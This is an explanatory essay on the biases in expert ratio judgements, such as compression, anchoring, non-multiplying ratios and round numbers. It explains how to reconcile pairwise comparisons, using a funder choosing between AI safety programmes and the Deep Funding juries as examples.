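Errors in the estimates also make the measured spread too large. If every intervention were equally good, but each estimate were wrong by a random factor of up to ten in either direction, the highest estimate could be 100 times the lowest. Real interventions do differ, but the highest estimates are usually inflated by error as well.

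A simple model gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Assume that the logarithms of the true values and of the errors both follow bell curves. Let ρ be the correlation between the logarithms of the estimates and of the true values, so that ρ = 1 means perfect estimates. An intervention with an estimate M times the median is then typically about

M^(ρ²)

times as good as the median. With a correlation of 0.9, a measured ratio of 100 shrinks to about 42. With a correlation of 0.5, it shrinks to about 3. 80,000 Hours reports similar results from another researcher's method, in which the top interventions lose about half of their apparent effectiveness at a correlation of 0.9 and are 50 times less effective than they seem at 0.5.

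The health dataset estimated that malaria nets provide 90 years of healthy life per $1,000, while GiveWell's 2022 figures imply about 6, 15 times lower. Some of the drop may be because charities had already taken the best opportunities, but 80,000 Hours attributes most of it to errors in the original estimate. Nobody re-estimated the median intervention as carefully, so the ratio between the nets and the median may have fallen by less than a factor of 15.

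After allowing for such problems, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, with the lower end more likely. Including interventions that are hard to measure beforehand, such as research and lobbying, could widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10. 80,000 Hours also says it would be reasonable to trust the global health experts' estimate over its own.

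If the true ratio to the mean is between 3 and 10, the lay medians of 1.5 to 2 are too low by a factor of 1.5 to 7, not 50. The Happier Lives Institute's median of 3 might not be too low. But the best single charity should beat the average of the top 2.5%, so this comparison somewhat understates how far off lay people are.

The Happier Lives Institute's own figures show how much depends on the choice of average. It measures benefits in WELLBYs, where one WELLBY is a one-point rise on a ten-point wellbeing scale for one person for one year. Plant and colleagues originally found the top five charities to be 142 times as cost-effective as the British charities in their sample. The Happier Lives Institute's *Living Review of WELLBY Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* now gives 66. The review has added more British charities, but the main reason for the drop is that it uses geometric means, while the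 142 comes from ordinary means of the costs. Here are three ways to average the review's current figures:

| Method | Top five charities | 15 British charities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean of cost per WELLBY | $19 | $2,714 | 139 |
| Geometric mean of cost per WELLBY | $18 | $1,204 | 66 |
| Ordinary mean of WELLBYs per $1,000 | 59.4 | 2.6 | 23 |

The geometric mean gives the same ratio whether it is applied to costs or to benefits. But the bottom row is the right comparison for finding how much better the top five are than a British charity picked at random from the list, because it averages the good that each $1,000 would do.

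The Happier Lives Institute's headline figure of 1,000 relies on more judgement. Its sample consists mostly of charities that somebody chose to evaluate, which the institute thinks are better than the charities most people support. It therefore made rough estimates for guide dogs and for help to homeless people, and found the top charity to be more than 3,000 times as cost-effective. It reached 1,000 by "somewhat splitting the difference".

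The 1,000 compares the best charities in the world with typical ones in rich countries, whereas the institute's survey asked about the best and the average "among all charities". Within the review's sample of 24, the top charity creates only about 6 times as many WELLBYs per dollar as the mean. That ratio is probably too low for charities in general, because the institute deliberately looked for very good ones. Still, the institute was wrong to say, when it published the survey, that the public's 3 is too low by a factor of more than 300.

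### What carries over to AI safety experts

No study has measured compression among AI safety experts. In some ways they resemble the global poverty experts, who knew their field and gave large ratios when asked the same explicit question to which the public gave small ones. But AI safety experts have nothing comparable to the decades of cost-effectiveness estimates that the poverty experts could draw on, so they may have to invent an answer when the organiser asks, as many lay people seem to have done.

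The charity figures compare the best charities in a large field with the average, whereas a funder's two programmes are more like two picked at random from the field. The figures therefore don't suggest that the ratio between audits and incident reporting should be anywhere near 100. If cost-effectiveness were spread as widely as in the 107 health interventions, and its logarithm followed a bell curve, half of all randomly chosen pairs would differ by less than a factor of about 8. With the narrower spread that 80,000 Hours found for British education, half would differ by less than a factor of 3. Measurement error inflates both figures. An expert who gives a ratio of 4 may therefore be right.

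Organisers also can't sensibly use the gap between experts and the public to correct answers. The experts' explicit median was 50 times the US adults', but multiplying every answer by 50 would turn a tie, which is an answer of 1, into 50. Stretching the answers on a logarithmic scale would leave ties unchanged, but a stretch that turns 2 into 100 also turns 4 into 10,000.

A better approach is to look for the mistakes that might cause compression. Overrating the weaker programme is the easiest to check, because it puts a limit on the ratio. If incident reporting removes a fraction f of the baseline risk, the audits can't remove more than all of it, so

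R ≤ 1 / f

An expert who thinks incident reporting would remove 40% of the risk of catastrophe can't give an R above 2.5. The organiser can ask for f and, if it seems very high for a $10 million programme, ask the expert to explain it before relying on the ratio.

The other explanations are harder to turn into a calculation, but the organiser can listen for them when people think aloud in the pilot. Someone who compares how well the two organisations would run their programmes but says little about how the programmes would affect the risk may be making the same mistake as donors who focus on overhead. Someone who says that funders would already have moved their money if one programme were much better is assuming that AI safety funding is an efficient market. That could be true, but the expert should have a reason to think so.

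Compression can lead the funder to choose the wrong programme when the prices differ. If the audits cost twice as much as incident reporting, an expert who compresses a true R of 4 to 1.5 lowers the cost-effectiveness ratio from 2 to 0.75, which makes incident reporting look like the better buy. If the funder is choosing between two programmes at the same price, compression does no harm, since a ratio of 1.5 favours the audits just as a ratio of 4 does. Compression could also make the funder spend too little on finding out which programme is better, since most of the people who read that charities differ by a factor of 1.5 declined to pay to learn which was best.

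## Other biases in numerical answers and how to reduce them

Psychologists have been asking people for ratios since the 1950s, mostly about the loudness of sounds or the brightness of lights. In a method called magnitude estimation, people give each sound or light a number in proportion to how strong it seems. Experimenters can measure the actual sound or light, so they can detect errors that would go unnoticed in a survey about AI safety. Because most of the stimuli were simple, the results are more useful for predicting what kinds of errors experts' ratios might contain than how large those errors will be.

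### The pull towards the middle

People's answers usually vary less than the things they are judging. In *Regression effect in psychophysical judgment* (1966), Stevens and Greenbaum had ten people give numbers to noises of different lengths. The longest noise lasted 23 times as long as the shortest, but its average number was only 15 times as large. This compression affects whichever quantity the person is adjusting. When people instead heard a number and made a noise of matching length, the noise they made for 40 lasted only 21 times as long as the noise they made for 1.

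Cicchini et al. (2021) report in *Uncertainty and prior assumptions rather than innate logarithmic encoding explain nonlinear number* that the same thing happens with estimates of almost every quantity. Their explanation is that people who are unsure of what they saw lean towards what seems typical. That can be sensible, but the middle of an answer scale is not evidence of how much an AI safety programme reduces risk.

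Psychologists often describe such answers with a power law:

stated ratio = (true ratio)^k

If k is below 1, the answers are compressed. For the noises, k was 0.87 when people chose the numbers. At that value, people would report a true R of 4 as 3.3 and a true R of 100 as 55.

The range of interventions on the list also affects experts' answers. Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021), in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, cite a 1968 review by the psychologist E. C. Poulton, which found that the range of stimuli explained 30% of the variation in k between experiments. Wider ranges tend to go with a lower k. If a funder lists the audits and incident reporting beside an international treaty that might remove a thousand times as much risk, experts may rate the two programmes as closer together than if they had compared only those two. k also tends to be lower when the reference is near one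 end of the range, so a reference intervention of moderate strength is safer.

Estimates of shares have a similar problem. Varey, Mellers and Birnbaum (1990) showed people squares of black and white dots and found that participants overestimated small proportions and underestimated large ones. Suppose audits and incident reporting each remove a tenth of a different threat, and an expert believes that the threat audits address makes up 90% of the risk and the other threat 10%. R is then 9. If this bias leads the expert to write 80% and 20% instead, R drops to 4.

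One remedy is to ask in both directions. When Stevens and Greenbaum's participants adjusted the length of the noise instead of the number, k was 1.20, up from 0.87. The average over both directions, and over similar trials with a light, was 1.03, which is almost exactly proportional.

For the funder's programmes, the organiser could fix the ratio and let the expert adjust the budget. At what budget would the audits remove ten times as much risk as incident reporting does with $10 million? An expert who thinks R is 4, and that the audits' effect grows in proportion to their budget, should answer $25 million. If the familiar $10 million pulls the answer down to $20 million, the implied R is 5. If the same expert answers 3.2 to the explicit-ratio question, the geometric mean of the two is 4. (These figures are invented, and diminishing returns would upset the calculation.)

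The reversed tipping-point question doesn't work as a substitute. The expert should say that $2.5 million of audits would match incident reporting, but a pull towards $10 million might raise the answer to $3.1 million, which again makes R 3.2. The two estimates of R would agree, but both would be too low.

### Subtracting instead of dividing

An expert asked how many times as much risk the audits remove may instead be judging how much more they remove. Birnbaum (1980) argued that people routinely do this, making the same comparison whether they are asked for a "ratio" or a "difference".

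Experimenters can test whether people judge both ratios and differences when asked to, because the two can rank pairs of numbers differently. For example, 6 − 4 is greater than 2 − 1, but 6/4 is less than 2/1. The experimenter has people judge many such pairs, once for ratios and once for differences. The two resulting orders will differ if people follow both instructions and match if they make only one kind of comparison.

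In the experiments that Birnbaum reviewed, people ranked pairs of items in the same order whether they were asked to judge ratios or differences. This happened even with numerals, where dividing should be easy. In *Judgments of differences and ratios of numerals*, Rose and Birnbaum (1975) had people divide a line to represent either the ratio of two numerals or the difference between them, and the two sets of answers were nearly identical.

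Identical orders suggest that people make a single comparison, which could be either division or subtraction. To find out which, Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) added tasks in which people compared one pair with another, and the answers across all six tasks fitted subtraction.

Some evidence conflicts with this. When Varey and colleagues asked participants to judge ratios and differences between the numbers of black and white dots, the participants used the operation they were asked to use. Other researchers have objected that the earlier experiments could have overlooked a second operation, and *Ratios and differences in perceptual comparison* (2018) describes the results of such studies as mixed. One interpretation is that people can divide when they have something to count but subtract when they have only impressions, which are mostly what experts have when they compare AI safety programmes.

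Here is how the error would affect the funder's programmes, with two larger programmes, C and D, for comparison. All the figures are invented.

| Pair | Risk removed (basis points) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reporting | 4 and 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C and D | 20 and 10 | 10 | 2 |

An expert who divides gives the higher ratio to the audits and incident reporting. An expert who subtracts gives it to C and D, and so understates the ratio between two small programmes relative to the ratio between two large ones. An organiser with a list of programmes can check for this as Birnbaum did, by asking for both the ratio and the difference for several pairs. If the pairs come out in the same order for both questions, the organiser can show the expert a case like the one in the table and ask them to reconsider.

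Thinking in differences causes another problem when people have to use numbers below the reference. In the usual brightness experiment, the reference light has the value 10, so darker lights must be rated between 0 and 10, while brighter lights have no upper limit. Mertens and colleagues suspected that people overlook this asymmetry and give darker lights numbers that are too extreme. They had 16 people use the usual scale, while another 18 first said whether the light was brighter or darker than the reference and then how many times brighter or darker, using numbers of at least 10. The second group gave darker lights less extreme ratings, and k rose from 0.44 to 0.55.

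Another 19 people chose "brighter" or "darker" first but then used the usual scale, and their k was 0.42. The improvement therefore came from the one-sided scale, not the extra question. A higher k doesn't prove greater accuracy, since nobody knows exactly how bright a light seemed to the person looking at it, but the result shows that the scale affects the answer.

An expert who thinks incident reporting is four times as good as the audits should enter 0.25, but might enter 0.1 because it looks suitably small. That answer would make incident reporting ten times as good. The default questions already avoid this by first asking which programme is better.

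### Anchoring on examples and scales

Anchoring is the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen. Participants in the charity experiments who read a ratio and later repeated it may have been anchored, or they may have believed it. The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it changed how it asked the public about human extinction.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the test in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute first asked several hundred people for the probability of extinction by 2100. It then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X".

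| Extinction by 2100 | Median when first asked | Median with examples and "1 in X" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

AI's share of the total hardly changed, rising from 40% to 50%, even though both probabilities fell by a factor of more than half a million. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask about ratios, but the share is only a ratio of medians, and respondents estimated both risks in the same format each time. An organiser who asked about one programme in percentages and the other as "1 in X" could get almost any ratio.

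The Forecasting Research Institute introduced the examples and the "1 in X" format together, so its test can't show which caused the fall. A commenter on its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed separating them by showing one group rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five.

The examples clearly affect some people's answers. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from its list, several participants chose the lowest one left. Karger was unsure whether they were badly calibrated or were trying to say that the risk was very low.

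Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez revised this to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. But lightning and bee stings both kill people often enough for the deaths to be counted, and nobody has a comparable list of known risk reductions for AI safety programmes.

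People disagree about whether anchoring also affected the experts in the institute's 2022 tournament. The experts and a group of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) received background material that listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. The experts' final median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. One critic argued that the list had kept the experts close to 5%. A participant who had put the risk at 22% suspected the opposite error, that people had treated the list's estimates of about 10% as extreme and hadn't wanted to go higher.

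A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that question format had probably affected the participants less than it affected the public, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The critic replied that the format had shifted the public's answers so much that experts could be far less susceptible and still change their answers by a factor of thousands.

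The list can't have determined the answers by itself, because the superforecasters read it too and their median was 0.38%, an eighth of the experts'. It could still have shifted both groups' answers in the same direction. To find out, the institute would have had to give the list to only a random half of the participants.

In a survey about the audits and incident reporting, even an instruction that "10 means ten times as much risk" could act as an anchor. The organiser can guard against this by leaving out such examples and last year's results. If people in the pilot can't understand the question without an example, the organiser can show an example using 2 to a random half of the experts and one using 20 to the rest. A large gap between the two groups' answers would reveal anchoring, though this method doesn't remove it.

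### Ratios that don't multiply

Health economists have long used a similar question to the tipping-point question, called the person trade-off, which asks about numbers of patients instead of dollars. For example, Baron and colleagues asked how many cures of blindness would be as good as ten cures of both blindness and deafness.

Ratios from such questions should multiply, so A:B times B:C should equal A:C. Baron and Ubel's participants often broke this rule.

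The rule also fails for simple sensations. Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000), in *Empirical evaluation of axioms fundamental to Stevens's ratio-scaling approach*, had people adjust the loudness of sounds. Making a sound twice as loud, and then making the result three times as loud, should match making the original six times as loud. In a significant number of cases, the two results differed.

Stevens and Greenbaum's results give an idea of how large such errors can be. On average, people matched a 5-second light with a 3-second noise, but they matched a 3-second noise with a 2.7-second light. The ratio of noise to light multiplied by the ratio of light to noise should be 1, and here it is

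(3 / 5) × (2.7 / 3) = 0.54

so going from light to noise and back loses almost half the original length. A tendency to hear noises as longer than lights can't explain this, because it would cancel out on the way back.

Suppose a third programme, C, would train regulators. An expert says that the audits remove 4 times as much risk as incident reporting, that incident reporting removes 5 times as much as C, and that the audits remove 10 times as much as C. These answers are inconsistent, because the first two imply that the audits remove 20 times as much as C. The organiser can show the expert all three answers and ask which they would like to change. Practice like that which Baron and colleagues gave their participants should also help. The organiser can also adjust the answers mathematically so that they agree, but this won't show which of them the expert got wrong.

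An expert who passes this test can still be badly biased. If someone's true ratios are 4, 5 and 20 and they report the square root of each, their answers are about 2, 2.2 and 4.5. The first two still multiply to give the third, but the third is less than a quarter of what it should be.

### Features that are easy to judge

People give more weight to features they find easy to judge, even when another feature matters more to them. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) showed this in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, using 94 Americans and two imaginary charities. Charity A spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. Charity B spent less on administration but saved fewer than half as many lives.

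| Average hypothetical donation | Charity A (more lives saved) | Charity B (lower overhead) |
|---|---|---|
| Each person saw one charity | $156 | $254 |
| Each person saw both | $310 | $102 |

People who saw only one charity couldn't easily tell whether five lives for $1,000 was good, but they could tell that 60% was a lot to spend on administration. Seeing the charities side by side gave people something to compare the five lives with.

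People still gave some weight to overhead when they saw both charities. In a second experiment, 201 people saw one or two charities from a set with varying overheads. When two charities appeared together, both with an overhead of 5%, people gave $358 to the one that saved five lives and $60 to the one that saved two. When the better charity's overhead was 90%, they gave it $241 and the other $161.

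Experts who rate the audits and incident reporting on separate pages could make a similar mistake. They might favour the audits because forty completed audits are easy to picture, while the benefit of one company learning about another's near miss is hard to judge. Their written reasons may reveal this if they mention staff and numbers of reports more often than effects on risk.

An explicit-ratio question has an advantage over ratings because it puts the programmes side by side. But the donors read how many lives each charity saved, while experts have to work out each programme's effect. The organiser can help by describing both programmes under the same headings and, before requesting the ratio, asking experts how each programme would prevent a catastrophe.

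### Round numbers

People prefer round numbers when they estimate ratios. *Relative frequencies of numerical responses in ratio estimation* (Baird, Lewis and Romer, 1970) examined several thousand estimates of length, area and distance. Below 10, people mostly used whole numbers. They preferred multiples of 5 and 10 from 10 to 100, and multiples of 50 and 100 above that. When the experimenters gave the reference shape a number, that number was the most common answer.

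Baird and colleagues calculated that rounding has little effect on the average unless people nearly agree. Experts' ratios usually differ by far more than the gaps between round numbers, so rounding should distort the geometric mean only slightly. It can distort the median more. If five experts answer 10 and four answer 5, the median is 10, but it falls to 5 if one expert switches from 10 to 5.

Rounding can also matter when the ratio is close to the point where the decision changes. Suppose the audits cost 1.5 times as much as incident reporting and an expert thinks R is about 1.4. Incident reporting is slightly better value for money, but if the expert rounds R up to 2, the audits look clearly better.

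Stevens and Greenbaum recommended not assigning a number to the reference, partly to stop answers from clustering at round numbers. This can't fully solve the problem, because Baird and colleagues found that people also preferred round numbers when they chose all the numbers themselves. A simpler approach for a funder is to accept round answers and ask a follow-up question when rounding could change the decision. In this example, the organiser would ask whether the audits remove more or less than 1.5 times as much risk.

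### Experts' interest in their own field

An expert who has spent ten years auditing AI models will probably rate audits more highly than other people do. They may know more about what audits achieve, or they may have chosen the work because they already believed in it. They may also hope that the funder will pay for more of it. The organiser can't tell from a high ratio alone which of these reasons explains it.

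The evidence on this is indirect. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyze the 2022 tournament in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters' median. For nuclear extinction, the specialists' median was 0.55%, seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%.

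Attachment to a field is only one possible reason for these gaps. People who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that they were more pessimistic in general. Recruitment may have contributed too, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament asked about risks, not interventions, and an expert can worry about AI without thinking that audits would help.

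General pessimism cancels out of R, but a preference for one programme doesn't. Suppose auditors tend to answer 8 and specialists in incident reporting tend to answer 2. A panel with five of each has a geometric mean of 4. With eight auditors and two specialists, the mean rises to 6.1, even though each group gives the same answers as before.

It is better to exclude only those who stand to receive the money, because excluding everyone who works on either programme would remove much of the panel's knowledge. It also helps to recruit similar numbers from each field, include some people from neither, and report each group's ratio separately.

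### Warning signs and remedies

"Tested" in this table means that researchers have tried the remedy on some kind of judgement, though not necessarily with AI safety experts.

| Bias | Warning sign | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the middle | Ratios for very different programmes fall in a narrow range | Also fix the ratio, ask for the budget, and average the results | Tested with lengths of noises and lights |
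| Subtracting instead of dividing | Pairs come in the same order for ratios and for differences | Show the expert an example where the orders differ | Plausible |
| Extreme answers below 1 | Experts who prefer B give more extreme ratios than those who prefer A | Ask which is better, then for a number above 1 | Tested with brightness and colour |
| Anchoring | Answers gather around an example or the end of a scale | Use an open box and leave out example numbers | Plausible; showing different examples to random halves only detects the problem |
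| Ratios that don't multiply | A:B times B:C differs from A:C | Give practice in consistency before the real questions | Tested with health judgements |
| Weight on easily judged features | Experts' reasons are about staff and outputs, not risk | Present the programmes side by side | Tested with donors |
| Round numbers | The median jumps when one expert changes an answer | Use the geometric mean, and follow up near the decision point | The mean is safe by calculation; the follow-up is plausible |
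| Interest in one's own field | Ratios differ by specialism | Balance the panel and report the groups separately | Plausible |

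## Turning many answers into one set of ratios

When multiplying two of an expert's ratios doesn't give the third, the expert has given two answers to the same question, and a panel of experts will give several more. The problem grows with the number of programmes. Suppose the funder is now considering twelve, including the audits and incident reporting. Before reconciling any answers, the organiser has to decide which pairs to ask about, because some sets of pairs can never reveal a contradiction.

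### Which pairs to ask about

| Design | Answers for n programmes | Answers for 12 | Can it reveal contradictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each programme with one reference | n − 1 | 11 | No |
| Knockout tournament | n − 1 | 11 | No |
| Divide 100 points | n | 12 | No |
| Compare each programme with the best and the worst | 2n − 3 | 21 | Yes |
| Sort the list by comparing pairs | Roughly n log₂ n at most | Up to 33 | Sometimes |
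| Two clusters that share a programme | Depends on the clusters | 36 | Yes, within a cluster |
| Compare every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 66 | Yes |

A single reference is the simplest design, but it makes every ratio depend on two answers, and an error in either one carries over. Suppose the expert's answers are typically wrong by a factor of 2, randomly too high or too low. Ratios between two programmes will then typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If the expert compares all 66 pairs, the errors mostly cancel and the typical error falls to a factor of about 1.3. The extra questions don't reduce a bias that affects every answer, such as compression, and few experts will answer 66 questions carefully.

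*The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making* (García-Zamora, Labella and Figueira, 2025) introduces the knockout design. The expert compares programmes two at a time, the better one goes through to the next round, and the organiser multiplies along the chain of matches to get all the other ratios. The ratios are always consistent, but only because the expert's answers give just one way to calculate each of them. García-Zamora and colleagues present this consistency as an advantage. However, a mistake in the final changes every ratio between programmes in opposite halves of the draw, and it could not be detected from the data.

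Experts can quickly divide 100 points among the programmes. If the audits get 40 and incident reporting gets 10, R is 4. But rounding to whole points distorts the ratios between programmes at the bottom of the list. An expert who would have given two of them 1.4 and 1.6 points writes 1 and 2, which turns a near tie into a ratio of 2. Also, if one programme is a treaty that reduces risk a thousand times as much as each of the others, the others all round to zero.

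Comparing programmes in groups helps when they differ this much. In *Clusters and pivots for evaluating a large number of alternatives in AHP*, Ishizaka has the judge put the list in rough order and split it into groups of at most seven, with neighbouring groups sharing one item, the pivot. The judge compares every pair within each group, and ratios between groups are calculated through the pivot. If the audits are worth 6 times the pivot, and the pivot is worth 5 times a programme in the lower group, the audits are worth 30 times that programme. In Ishizaka's example, which ranks twelve suppliers by quality, this takes 36 comparisons instead of 66. However, an error about the pivot affects every comparison between the groups it links.

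Comparing every programme with the best and the worst works only if experts can name those two. Jurors in a funding experiment called Deep Funding were uncomfortable picking the least valuable of 98 software projects, partly because many jurors hadn't read the whole list. The organisers dropped the question.

For twelve programmes, a reasonable compromise is to compare eleven with a single reference programme and add four extra pairs, which makes 15 questions. Each extra pair completes a triangle with the reference, so the organiser gets four checks on consistency. The extra pairs should include the programmes most likely to compete for the money.

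Experts can also divide the comparisons among themselves, as long as a chain of comparisons connects every programme to every other. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) describes a ranking of the 149 teams at the 2010 Chess Olympiad that used only 810 matches, about 7% of the possible pairings. But if a single comparison connects two halves of the list, every ratio between a programme in one half and a programme in the other depends on one expert's opinion.

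### Fitting ratios to one expert's answers

The earlier expert compared the audits (A), incident reporting (B) and training for regulators (C), and answered A:B = 4, B:C = 5 and A:C = 10, although the first two answers imply that A:C is 20.

The usual remedy is least squares on logarithms. The organiser looks for a value w for each programme, so that the ratios between the values are as close as possible to the expert's answers on a logarithmic scale. If a(i,j) is the stated ratio of programme i to programme j, the organiser minimises

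the sum, over the pairs that the expert compared, of [log a(i,j) − log(w(i)/w(j))]²

With three programmes, no software is necessary. The mismatch is a factor of 4 × 5 / 10 = 2. Least squares divides it evenly among the three answers, so each one moves by the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. The two answers that are too high for the third go down, and the third goes up:

A:B = 4 / 1.26 ≈ 3.2

B:C = 5 / 1.26 ≈ 4.0

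A:C = 10 × 1.26 ≈ 12.6

The three ratios now multiply correctly. *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (2017) gives a shortcut for cases where the expert has compared every pair. Each programme's value is the geometric mean of its ratios to all the programmes, including itself. For A this is the cube root of 1 × 4 × 10, or 3.42, and for B it is the cube root of 1/4 × 1 × 5, or 1.08. The ratio of A to B is then 3.42 / 1.08, which is again about 3.2.

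Other methods can give different ratios when there are four or more programmes. The main alternative uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, and its results can change if the organiser inverts all the ratios. Least squares on logarithms doesn't have this problem. *A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method* (Csató, 2017) proves that it is the only method that both reproduces any set of answers that is already consistent and is unaffected by an error that multiplies the ratios of A to B, B to C and C to A by the same factor.

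Because of the second property, the fitted ratios don't show how inconsistent the expert's answers are. Doubling A:B, B:C and C:A changes the expert's answers for A:B, B:C and A:C from 4, 5 and 10 to 8, 10 and 5. The fitted ratios are still 3.2, 4.0 and 12.6. But the first two answers now imply that A:C is 8 × 10 = 80, while the expert's answer is 5. The mismatch is a factor of 16, and relying on this expert's numbers would be rash. The organiser should therefore always report the mismatch alongside the fitted ratios.

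Fitted ratios can contradict the expert about which programme is better. Csató and Bozóki give an example with six items in which the item the expert named as best comes second. With whole-number answers from 2 to 9 and the best-and-worst design, this happens in only 56 of about 134 million possible sets of answers.

### When to go back to the expert

The mismatch roughly shows how noisy the answers are. If an expert's answers are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, at random, the typical mismatch in a triangle is about 2, because the three errors partly cancel, so a mismatch of 2 is unremarkable. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* gives an example in which a user's ratios of 50 and 100 imply a third ratio of 5,000, but the user's direct answer is about 1,000, a mismatch of 5. Researchers who compared AI safety grants also gave inconsistent answers.

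A common test, from the mathematician Thomas Saaty, accepts a set of answers if it is less than a tenth as inconsistent as random answers between 1/9 and 9. For three programmes, that allows a mismatch of up to a factor of about 2.6. The limit is only a convention, and it suits a scale that stops at 9 better than a box where experts can enter any number.

The organiser can't tell from a single triangle which answer is wrong, but can often tell after adding a fourth programme. Suppose the same expert says that A removes 10 times as much risk as D, that B removes 2.5 times as much as D, and that D removes twice as much as C. Going from A to C gives 20 through either B or D, so the direct answer of 10 is the one to ask about. If the organiser calculates the ratios without asking, A:C comes out at 14.1 and A:B falls from 4 to 3.4, even though the expert's other five answers are consistent with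 one another. If the expert changes the 10 to 20, A:B stays at 4.

An online form can run this check as the answers come in. Csató and Bozóki describe a person who compared six summer houses in pairs. The inconsistency jumped at the seventh comparison, when the person rated one house 7 times as attractive as another, although the earlier answers implied a ratio of about 31. If the form used the customary scale, which stops at 9, the person could not have answered 31, so the scale may have caused the jump.

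Going back to the expert takes time, so the organiser should do it only when the answers contradict each other about order (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) or when a mismatch affects the decision. For example, if the audits cost 11 times as much as training regulators, the training is better value at a ratio of 10, but the audits are better value at 12.6. The expert could resolve that mismatch by reconsidering the answers, which is better than averaging them. Least squares can handle small mismatches that don't affect the decision.

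An expert asked to compare two programmes in both directions may give inconsistent answers. Suppose they say that A removes 4 times as much risk as B, and later that B removes half as much as A. Magnot (2026), in *Noisy Nonreciprocal Pairwise Comparisons*, points out that this difference needn't be random error. The expert may favour whichever programme the question names first. In that case, both answers are too high by a factor of √(4 × 0.5), or about 1.4, and R is 4 / 1.4 ≈ 2.8. Treating the difference as noise also gives 2.8, but makes the expert look less reliable than they are.

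Consistency is also separate from agreement. The log of each answer is the difference between the logs of two interventions' values, plus an error. The size of an expert's errors measures consistency, while the differences between experts' fitted values measure agreement. For example, if one expert answers 4, 5 and 20 and another answers 1/4, 1/5 and 1/20, both are perfectly consistent, but in every comparison they disagree about which intervention reduces risk more.

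### What the Deep Funding juries did

Deep Funding divides money among open-source software projects that support Ethereum, a blockchain. Jurors who know the software see two projects, choose the more valuable one and say how many times more valuable it is. The multiplier originally ranged from 1 to 1,024. Like AI safety programmes, the projects have no measured value to check the answers against.

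Niemerg, who developed the jury's later software, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that 45 jurors in the trial made about 650 comparisons over nine months. They disagreed 40% of the time about which project was more valuable. Their median multiplier was 5, but after Niemerg reconciled all the comparisons, the median ratio between two projects was only 1.8. Niemerg concluded that jurors had exaggerated the differences by a factor of about 3.

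That would be the opposite of compression, but the figures don't establish it, because disagreement alone could produce the same gap. If 60% of jurors say one project is 5 times as valuable as another, and 40% say the reverse, the geometric mean is 5^0.2, or about 1.4. No juror in this example has exaggerated. Unsure jurors also have to pick a winner and a multiplier of at least 1, so any error about two equally valuable projects looks like a difference between them.

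Gasquez, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, analysed 407 of the comparisons, from 37 jurors. No juror contradicted themselves about the order of projects, but some multipliers conflicted. For example, a juror might rate A at 3 times B and B at 2 times C, but A at only 2 times C instead of the implied 6. The lack of contradictions about order is weak evidence of consistency, because the median juror made only 12 comparisons among more than 40 projects. If the pairs were random, there would be only about a 2% chance that those 12 included any three projects all compared with one another.

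A few extreme answers strongly influenced the results. One juror made 17 of the 407 comparisons, and removing that juror's answers changed the projects' scores by an average of 34%, while removing any other juror's changed them by less than 6%. In another case, a juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After this answer was reconciled with everyone else's, Solidity received about a quarter of all the funding. Niemerg points out that the juror had no way to see this consequence and may not have intended it.

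Logarithms reduce the influence of extreme answers, but squaring the misses restores some of it. Suppose the other comparisons imply a ratio of 2. An answer of 5 then misses by 0.4 on a base-10 logarithmic scale and an answer of 999 misses by 2.7, so the second counts about 46 times as much in the sum of squares. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, report that the organisers used Huber loss for part of the project, which squares small misses but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. In the notes *Deep Funding*, Gasquez reports that one project still got 30% of the weight in the pilot that used Huber loss, more than jurors thought reasonable, and that the choice of formula has a very large effect on who gets the money. An organiser should therefore choose the formula before seeing any answers.

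The next round had $350,000 to divide among 98 projects and their dependencies, and the organisers changed a good deal:

- Jurors see an AI-written summary of each project, which was the feature they praised most.
- They also see which project an AI model would choose, with its multiplier and reasons.
- They can skip a pair they don't feel qualified to judge.
- They begin by picking the three projects they consider most valuable, so that the projects likely to get the most money also get the most comparisons.
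- A committee accepts only the judgements that have strong written reasons.

The summaries and the option to skip would suit a panel on AI safety. Showing jurors the AI model's multiplier is a bad idea if the funder wants independent opinions, because it could anchor their estimates, and nobody could tell afterwards whether a juror agreed with the model or deferred to it. The committee's judgments may also be biased, since members may find reasons stronger when they agree with the conclusion.

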